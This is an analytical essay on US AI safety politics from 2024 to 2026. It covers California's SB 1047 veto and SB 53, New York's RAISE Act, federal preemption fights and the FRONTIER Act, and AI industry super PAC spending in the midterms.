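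The bill originally offered that group two things: a rule requiring developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Wiener dropped the pricing rule in August. CalCompute stayed in the bill but depended on money from a later budget. After the veto, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) gave the loss of CalCompute as much prominence as the loss of the safety rules. The cluster did not win over opponents such as the Chamber of Progress, the technology lobby that also defends AI training on copyrighted works, which praised CalCompute but still opposed the bill.

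The whistleblower clause protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, former OpenAI employees who had criticised the company, backed the bill. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also backed it in an open letter.

The unions that supported the bill got almost nothing specific from it. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported support from SAG-AFTRA, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which has nearly two million members, and the National Organization for Women. The actors' letter mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks but also the theft of performers' likenesses, which the bill did not address. The National Organization for Women saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology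 companies accountable. These groups brought members and political contacts that the Center for AI Safety lacked and, judging by the bill's text, did not ask Wiener to add a jobs clause in return. Individual supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

On 17 September Newsom went to the headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, to sign two of its own bills, which restricted digital replicas of living and dead performers. A week later the union's president and chief negotiator joined more than 125 people from the entertainment industry in urging him to sign SB 1047 too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). The union therefore supported SB 1047 even after getting its own laws, unlike the telephone companies, which dropped out in 1998 once they had theirs. But it already had what it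 wanted most, so Newsom risked less by disappointing it on a bill about something else, though nobody has shown that he planned it that way.

### The case against the bill

Google, Meta and OpenAI each wrote letters opposing SB 1047. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned even harder against it. The Chamber of Commerce's allies included associations of fuel retailers and land title companies, whose members were unlikely to train a frontier model. Congressional Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren urged a veto. Lofgren had also opposed SOPA. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the bill would hurt open AI development.

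The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. Stigler's theory suggests those developers would have welcomed the bill if that had been its main effect, but three of them fought it. Anthropic's cautious approval and the support of Musk, who owns the developer xAI, are weak evidence for the argument.

A harder question was who should be responsible for what other people do to a model after its release. In *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies compared a developer to an engine maker that is "automatically liable" when somebody else builds a dangerous car. This comparison overstated developers' liability under the bill, which mainly required reasonable care and counted a harm only if the model had materially helped cause it.

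But the Chamber had a point about open models. The Assembly committee cited a leaked estimate that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It also cited OpenAI's advice that 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens, could begin to change a model's behaviour. A stranger could therefore alter a model with about one 65-millionth of the data used to train it, and the original developer would remain responsible for the result. The Chamber concluded that the bill would stop companies from releasing large open models. A supporter could accept these figures and reply that developers must check for danger before release because safeguards are so easy to remove.

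Opponents also warned of economic disaster, but investors did not seem to expect one. The day before the veto, prediction market prices implied about a one-in-three chance that the bill would become law. If investors had thought the law would cut the value of AI companies by 9%, the veto should have raised share prices by about 3%. But the shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. This is decent evidence against the direst predictions for large companies, but weaker evidence about start-ups and open developers, most of which have no publicly traded shares.

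### Why Newsom vetoed it

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate agreed to the final text 30–9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Newsom also vetoed the Teamsters' two truck bills, which had passed by much larger margins. He vetoed the second one two days before he vetoed SB 1047.

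In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

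The Chamber of Commerce had complained in August that the threshold was both too broad and too narrow, although some supporters replied to Newsom that nobody had opposed the bill for covering too few models. Still, Newsom's objection probably did not decide the matter, because the law he signed a year later also selects models by computing power, regardless of where people use them. A defender could say that a crude threshold matters less when the duties attached to it are light, but then the real issue would be how heavy the duties are. Regulating uses instead of models would also do little about the harms the bill was meant to prevent, since a terrorist retraining an open model would not comply with rules on its use.

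Critics of the veto pointed to Newsom's donors. Ron Conway, an investor who gave $200,000 to the campaign against recalling Newsom in 2021 and rallied technology companies against the recall, reportedly lobbied against the bill. This shows that opponents had access to the governor, but not that donations determined his decision. Newsom may have been reluctant to restrict an industry important to California, as the truck vetoes suggest. Opposition from Pelosi and other Democrats also made the veto politically safer. The week before the veto, Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that with bills like this one "it depends on who the last person on the call was". If he meant it, personal access to him mattered more than a few extra votes in the Assembly.

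### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, with Li as one of its three leaders. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the two least controversial parts of SB 1047. The group's report, published in June 2025, favoured public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, but did not endorse a particular bill. Wiener added disclosure and reporting duties to SB 53 in July. Li had opposed SB 1047, so her role in writing the report made it harder for the industry to dismiss those ideas as alarmist.

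Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as writing into law what companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised voluntarily, but amendments kept narrowing the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis dated 2 September, still listed a requirement that operators of computing clusters collect information about their customers, which was absent from the Legislature's summary of the 5 September text. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

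| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Anyone training a model above 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Same computing threshold, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No general ban |
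| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Penalties | Up to 10% or 30% of training computing costs, plus damages, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on managing catastrophic risks |
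| Public computing cluster | Yes, if funded | Yes, if funded |

The largest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was in liability. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing power for one model, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm, and a court could have added damages. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.1% of that spending. SB 53 is stronger in one respect, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own published safety plan even if no one has been hurt.

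KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill and asked for national rules instead. The SEIU supported SB 53, as it had the vetoed bill. Encode and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project, a safety group, joined them on SB 53.

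### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, between California's two bills. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who, like Wiener, later ran for Congress. The version the legislature passed was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

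Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it afterwards, as the state allows. The agreed changes replaced much of the text with language modelled on SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. They also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is tighter than California's, and gained a new state office to oversee developers. A developer already complying with SB 53 would therefore have had to change fairly little.

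### Why the second bill passed

The votes do not support the idea that SB 53 became law because it had a broader coalition than SB 1047. The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29–8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* records, almost the same as the 30–9 for SB 1047. An earlier vote on SB 53 was 37–0, but that was before Wiener added the disclosure duties. SB 1047 also had the support of two large unions and Musk, and Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had worked out together. The coalition got a bill through the legislature in both years, but it could not get the governor's signature in 2024.

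Division within the industry explains somewhat more. Anthropic had given SB 1047 only hedged approval but endorsed SB 53 outright, so Newsom could point to a leading developer that wanted the law. But the industry was divided in 2024 too, and OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills.

The evidence best supports the view that the second bill became law because it demanded less. Both bills reached the same governor with similar support from legislators, but the second no longer contained the provisions the industry had fought hardest. The governor's office had also helped write the second bill. In New York, a different governor agreed to sign an AI safety bill only after similar cuts.

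Other conditions also changed between the two bills. In 2024 the Chamber of Commerce argued that the federal government "IS acting", citing President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. Newsom had already written in his veto message that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. The expert report also let Newsom sign a bill that followed from his own initiative. Nobody sent him SB 1047's liability rules again in 2025, so there is no way to tell whether he would have accepted them by then.

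The vetoed bill, SB 1047, may have helped a different law pass a year later. Newsom had promised to work with the legislature on a replacement, and a second veto would have been harder to defend. If the bill did help, the unions and actors who backed it contributed to the later law, though it was not the one they had asked for.

### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is still in force, despite federal attempts to override state AI laws. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group said the company had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its safety plan required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this and argued that the plan required them only if a model could also work on its own for long periods.

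The dispute shows a weakness in making companies follow plans they write themselves. A precise promise is easy to enforce, so a company that wants to avoid fines has a reason to write a vague one. Under SB 1047, a company with a vague plan would still have had to show it had taken reasonable care.

Most other evidence about the law is not yet public. Developers report incidents confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Until then, outsiders can read the safety plans but cannot tell whether companies are reporting incidents they would otherwise have kept private. The RAISE Act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

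## The fight over blocking state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress nearly blocked SB 53 before California had passed it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a provision to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Its opponents ranged from the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of blocking state laws have since tried lawsuits and conditions on federal money. They have also proposed combining a block with laws on children's safety and performers' voices, or with a federal AI safety law. Neither kind of deal had passed by early December 2026.

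### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending changes. Reconciliation, a procedure reserved for budget measures, allowed the Senate to pass the package by a simple majority instead of the sixty votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. The House approved the package by 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House text covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems that entered interstate commerce, and exempted laws with criminal penalties. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money so that it would qualify as a budget measure.

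Companies had a reasonable complaint about state laws. A developer that offers one chatbot nationwide cannot easily build fifty versions, so the strictest state may set the rules for everyone. CCIA, the technology trade association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue based on CCIA's assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The bill count is therefore better evidence of the problem than the estimate. An obvious weakness of the moratorium was that it would have suspended state rules without putting federal ones in their place.

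Few people noticed the provision before the House voted. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about it and would have voted no if she had. The package passed by one vote, so her opposition would have defeated it unless party leaders had found another supporter.

As Woolf recounts in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the opposition then grew quickly and included union leaders and religious conservatives. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors wrote that they supported Trump's vision of American dominance in AI but opposed losing their power to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the ban would undo a new law protecting children, and her legislature would not meet again for two years. Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that the ban also threatened state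 rules on intimate deepfakes, elections and job discrimination.

### Nashville and Senator Blackburn

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had a further reason to object. Nashville is a centre of the American music business, and in March 2024 Tennessee had enacted the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) after record labels and musicians' groups campaigned for it. State law already protected a person's name, photograph and likeness. The act added the voice, and it let people sue the makers of software whose main purpose was to imitate a particular person without permission. A record label could sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. The software clause regulated AI tools directly, so it was the kind of rule the moratorium could have suspended.

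At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Blackburn argued that Congress should not block such state laws until it had passed national protections. She was already sponsoring two bills to provide them. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a national right against unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to children. So Blackburn did not object to preemption in principle, and anyone who wanted her vote knew they could offer these protections in return.

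Blackburn's vote was valuable because it could be the 51st for an amendment to remove the moratorium. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson among the Republicans who rebelled. If all 47 Democrats and independents joined those three, the vote would tie and the amendment would fail. Other Republicans might also have provided the 51st vote.

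On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted several kinds of state law, including those on:

- children's online safety and child sexual abuse material
- the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness
- unfair or deceptive business practices

An exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company sued under the ELVIS Act could have argued that the lawsuit was such a burden, and a court would have had to decide whether the exemption still protected the law. Laws on catastrophic risk had no specific exemption. California could still have passed SB 53 that September, but a state that took the broadband money could not have enforced such a law until 2030.

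The compromise lasted about a day. Bannon and others angrily contacted Blackburn's office, and she withdrew her support, saying that the text could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, then proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that everyone realised at about one in the morning that the moratorium did not have the votes. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

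The 99 to 1 margin therefore exaggerates the opposition. Once the moratorium was going to lose, senators who liked it gained nothing by defending it. A vote a few hours earlier would probably have been close.

The music industry's role in the defeat can also be overstated. It gave Blackburn, an important senator, a reason to resist, and its influence probably explains why the compromise mentioned voices. But the compromise already had an exemption for voice and likeness when she abandoned it. Unless the clause on burdens had alarmed the record labels, the final pressure on her must have come mostly from people with other objections, such as Bannon and the child-safety groups.

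### Pressure without a statute

By November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That month Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365.

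A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so this order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, much as Cruz had proposed. The order also directed officials to draft a preemption law for Congress that would not override state child-safety laws, a concession to some of the moratorium's most effective opponents.

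The pressure may have worked in some states. In Colorado, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a 2024 law on AI systems that make important decisions about people. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced it with a law that mainly requires notifying people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version had lost many important testing requirements. Colorado's governor had doubted the original law from the start, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

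In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the White House sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) adds that Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator. In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the framework for a national law, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration said it believed that training AI models on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws", as quoted by Tech Jack Solutions, a technology consultancy. It also advised Congress not to interfere with the courts' handling of the question. Rightsholders could therefore keep suing, but they could not expect the administration to help them get paid for training data.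 It was easier to offer them protection against imitation, which OpenAI and YouTube had already supported by endorsing the 2025 version of NO FAKES.

### The June 2026 offer

In June Blackburn was negotiating again, this time with the White House. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) described the terms as three years of preemption in exchange for KOSA, NO FAKES and age verification. A spokesperson for Blackburn told Axios that this was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety" (*White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws*, 2026).

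PYMNTS, citing the Washington Post, reports that White House officials and the House's two top Republicans had discussed how to slip preemption into an online safety package without provoking too much opposition. One tactic was to add NO FAKES to win over Blackburn.

The June package would have given the moratorium's opponents very different things:

| Opponent of the moratorium | What the package offered | What it left out |
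|---|---|---|
| Record labels and performers | A national right against digital imitation | Payment for AI training |
| Child-safety groups | Duties for platforms and age checks | A free hand for states to go further |
| Unions | NO FAKES, which mattered to the actors' union | Protection against job losses |
| AI safety advocates | Nothing reported | Tests or limits for advanced models |

An offer like this can work without winning over every group. Suppose that 45 senators favour preemption and 35 would never accept it. Of the other 20, ten care mainly about children online, six about musicians and four about catastrophic risk. If the package satisfies the first two groups, it gets 61 votes, one more than the 60 it needs. The four senators worried about catastrophic risk then can't stop the bill, even if they remain unpersuaded.

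The negotiators had not settled the wording that would determine how much safety advocates could lose. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Blackburn's office described the plan as "subject-matter" preemption. If that meant overriding state laws only on the subjects of the three bills, SB 53 might have survived. But a ban on state regulation of AI development would have blocked it.

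The talks soon ran into trouble. By 24 June, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) was reporting that factions in the White House disagreed about how much to preempt. The House and Senate were also far apart. A House committee had just produced a rival package without KOSA's main provision, a "duty of care" requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Most importantly for the coalition, child-safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws, even to get a bill they had wanted for years.

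According to Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids from Online Threats*, pro-family conservative groups also wanted two other bills in return, one on minors' use of chatbots and one requiring age checks on pornography sites. The James Madison Institute instead urged the administration to abandon the deal, because it thought the child-safety and deepfake bills would restrict Americans' freedom of speech too much.

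The House passed its own child-safety package that summer (Miller 2026, *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety*). On 30 September, Cruz blocked a Blackburn bill that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. The larger trade had not become law by the end of November.

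Safety advocates were lucky in this outcome. The obstacles Axios listed came from child-safety groups, disagreements between the two chambers and divisions inside the White House. If those parties had agreed, safety advocates would have had little to offer anyone in return for holding out.

### Preemption in exchange for safety rules

On 4 June two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different trade in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people used the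 models.

In June, safety advocates and rightsholders each had laws to defend against the draft's preemption clause. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed the laws the draft would affect, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Rightsholders use such summaries to find out who has copied their work.

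Safety groups differed over the draft's merits but not over preemption. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The group's statement, MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*, appealed to a wide range of allies by naming state laws that protected artists, children and civil rights. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

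Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Two weeks later, Massachusetts groups including a disability rights organisation asked Trahan to reconsider, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. On the right, Texas Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

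### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as SB 53. A developer's duties increase with its size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

1. Every frontier developer has to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks before or when it deploys the model, and report serious safety incidents to the government.
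2. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years has to publish and follow a safety plan, with an independent audit each year.
3. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending has to hire a licensed outside body to judge continuously whether its safeguards are adequate.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days.

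The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws in several respects. A company with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending is exempt from SB 53's main duties because its revenue is too low, but the federal bill would require it to publish a safety plan. Fines could also be much larger, since SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation and the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored one duty for 90 days could be fined $90 million.

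In exchange, states could impose no "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the clause's targets, which suggests that it would block existing laws despite the word "new". State laws on children, consumer protection and the use of AI would remain.

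The narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft. Its policy lawyer now called the bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored both of California's bills, thought the new version "meaningfully better" but said important problems remained. AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. These comments come from the office's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a collection of praise for the bill. The people it quoted worked mostly for AI policy and safety groups, and none represented a union, a record label or CCIA.

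Americans for Responsible Innovation was still dissatisfied. It pointed out that preemption would begin immediately, although the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The three-year limit on preemption had also disappeared, and developers would normally still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, noted that the June draft had protected whistleblowers throughout the AI industry, but the July bill did not mention them.

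The timing objection is strong. States could not add new duties during the gap, and if courts applied the clause to existing laws, developers might temporarily have fewer obligations than before. Congress could fix this fairly easily by delaying preemption until the federal rules took effect. Whether to give up state power permanently is a harder question, because a later administration could enforce the federal law weakly and leave the states unable to respond.

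The narrower clause also changed who had a reason to fight. California's law on training data no longer seemed to be at risk, which was good for rightsholders, and child-safety laws had explicit protection, which was good for children's groups. The main state laws still under threat were the ones safety advocates had worked for. If those advocates decided that the federal rules were not worth losing these laws, they would have fewer allies in saying so than they had in June.

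### From a ceiling to a floor

The Senate was working on a similar exchange. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), citing Reuters, described a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. Gold, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), considered it the bill most likely to advance that year. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached a floor vote by mid-September.

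On 19 November, after the elections had given Democrats control of the next Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption. The full text was still to come. The three versions would treat state laws quite differently:

| Version | State laws it would block | State laws it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Laws on using or deploying AI |
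| July bill | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | General laws, laws on using AI, and laws protecting minors |
| November summary | Laws less protective than the federal one | Stronger state laws as well |

Suppose the final law gave developers seven days to report an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would stand because it is stricter, but the federal deadline would replace California's ordinary 15-day one. Other comparisons would be harder. A state law might have a shorter deadline but much smaller fines, and companies would probably ask the courts to decide whether it was "more protective" overall.

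A floor meets the main objection from ARI and the other safety groups, but it gives up much of what the industry wanted. A release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the July bill as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". Under a floor, companies would gain some consistency across states with weak laws or none, but the strictest states could still impose tougher rules.

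The change came after months of pressure on Trahan at home and two weeks after the elections, so either could explain it. Democrats were also planning further rules. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described a debate among Senate Democrats over how to legislate quickly. Chris Van Hollen, who was running to lead them, promised independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will have to start again in January 2027, because unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends.

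### Opposition as a basis for an alliance

Bannon and Sanders could disagree about what AI rules should say as long as they agreed that states should remain free to write some. This made the 2025 coalition easy to assemble and hard to discredit. Its win was also useful because California and New York passed frontier safety laws while Congress passed none, and a moratorium would have made both state laws nearly worthless.

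The same lack of agreement limited what the coalition could ask for. The Republican governors wanted states to decide, and some of them would have been happy with very light regulation. Blackburn wanted two federal laws, and safety advocates wanted developers to test their models. These differences didn't matter while they were all opposing the same provision. To support a bill, however, each group has to say what it would accept, and the FRONTIER Act's known supporters are a much narrower set of organisations than the moratorium's opponents.

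A coalition against a bill in Congress also gives state laws limited protection from challenges elsewhere. The senators who removed the moratorium could not stop the Justice Department from going to court or Colorado's legislature from rewriting its own law. Defending state laws one at a time takes local members and steady funding, and CCIA was better equipped for state-by-state work than most of the groups that had written to senators in June 2025.

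Coalition members can also drop their opposition in exchange for concessions. The June package offered child-safety groups such a trade, and they hesitated, which suggests that some valued state power for its own sake. But one unfinished negotiation is weak evidence, and a better offer might have persuaded them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered safety advocates a similar trade, with stronger federal rules if they gave up the state laws they had just won, and several groups were willing to consider it.

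Floor preemption would spare them that choice, but it also gives companies less reason to support the bill. A bill without industry support would still need sixty votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

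## The 2026 midterm elections: safety advocates and AI company money

AI companies and their investors disagreed about preemption, and in 2026 they funded opposing sides in the elections for Congress. The super PAC network Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national standard. A rival network called Public First, with money from Anthropic and its staff, wanted stronger safeguards. Public First allied safety advocates with part of the industry they hoped to regulate.

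### The networks and their donors

According to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network has one arm for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission) and a third that promotes data centres (Building the Future). By April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, Axios reports in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

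By the autumn, some donors to Leading the Future were having second thoughts. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had reported no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. Ron Conway, the investor who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, regretted donating, according to his spokesman.

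Public First started a few months after Leading the Future in order to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded its central non-profit, Public First Action. It also has super PACs for each party and one for both. The non-profit had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that and gave another $20 million in July, bringing its share to at most about two-fifths of what the group had raised by then.

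When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the first gift as money for candidates. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because the recipient can shift its other money to elections. Suppose a non-profit has $10 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the non-profit can spend the whole $10 million on elections. Tax rules also stop this kind of non-profit from making elections its main activity, so a bigger education budget leaves room for more election spending.

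Outsiders cannot trace much of this money, because the non-profit does not have to name its donors. It passed nearly $10 million to the super PAC that backed Alex Bores in New York, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, had pointed out in the spring that the original sources of Public First's campaign money were undisclosed. Some donors are public, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Leading the Future also has a disclosure problem. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, but the super PACs deny it.

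Two smaller groups sought stricter rules without AI company funding. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, which draws support from tech workers and from unions of teachers and professors. It campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety. Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic strategists including Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, announced $4 million in spending in October. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) calls these groups "AI Populists" because they think the main problem is who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance told TechCrunch that it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic", a goal that would also apply to Anthropic's donations. Hashim and Irwin report that by mid-October the group had spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future.

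### Why the totals differ

Published spending totals for the elections range from $29 million to $250 million, depending on what they count. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the highest total, which includes $170 million spent by cryptocurrency super PACs. Without them, the total falls to about $80 million. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives the lowest total because it counts only groups that promote AI, not those that want it regulated. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a figure between these two, which covers only the two largest networks' spending in the primaries.

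| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | AI and crypto super PACs | White |
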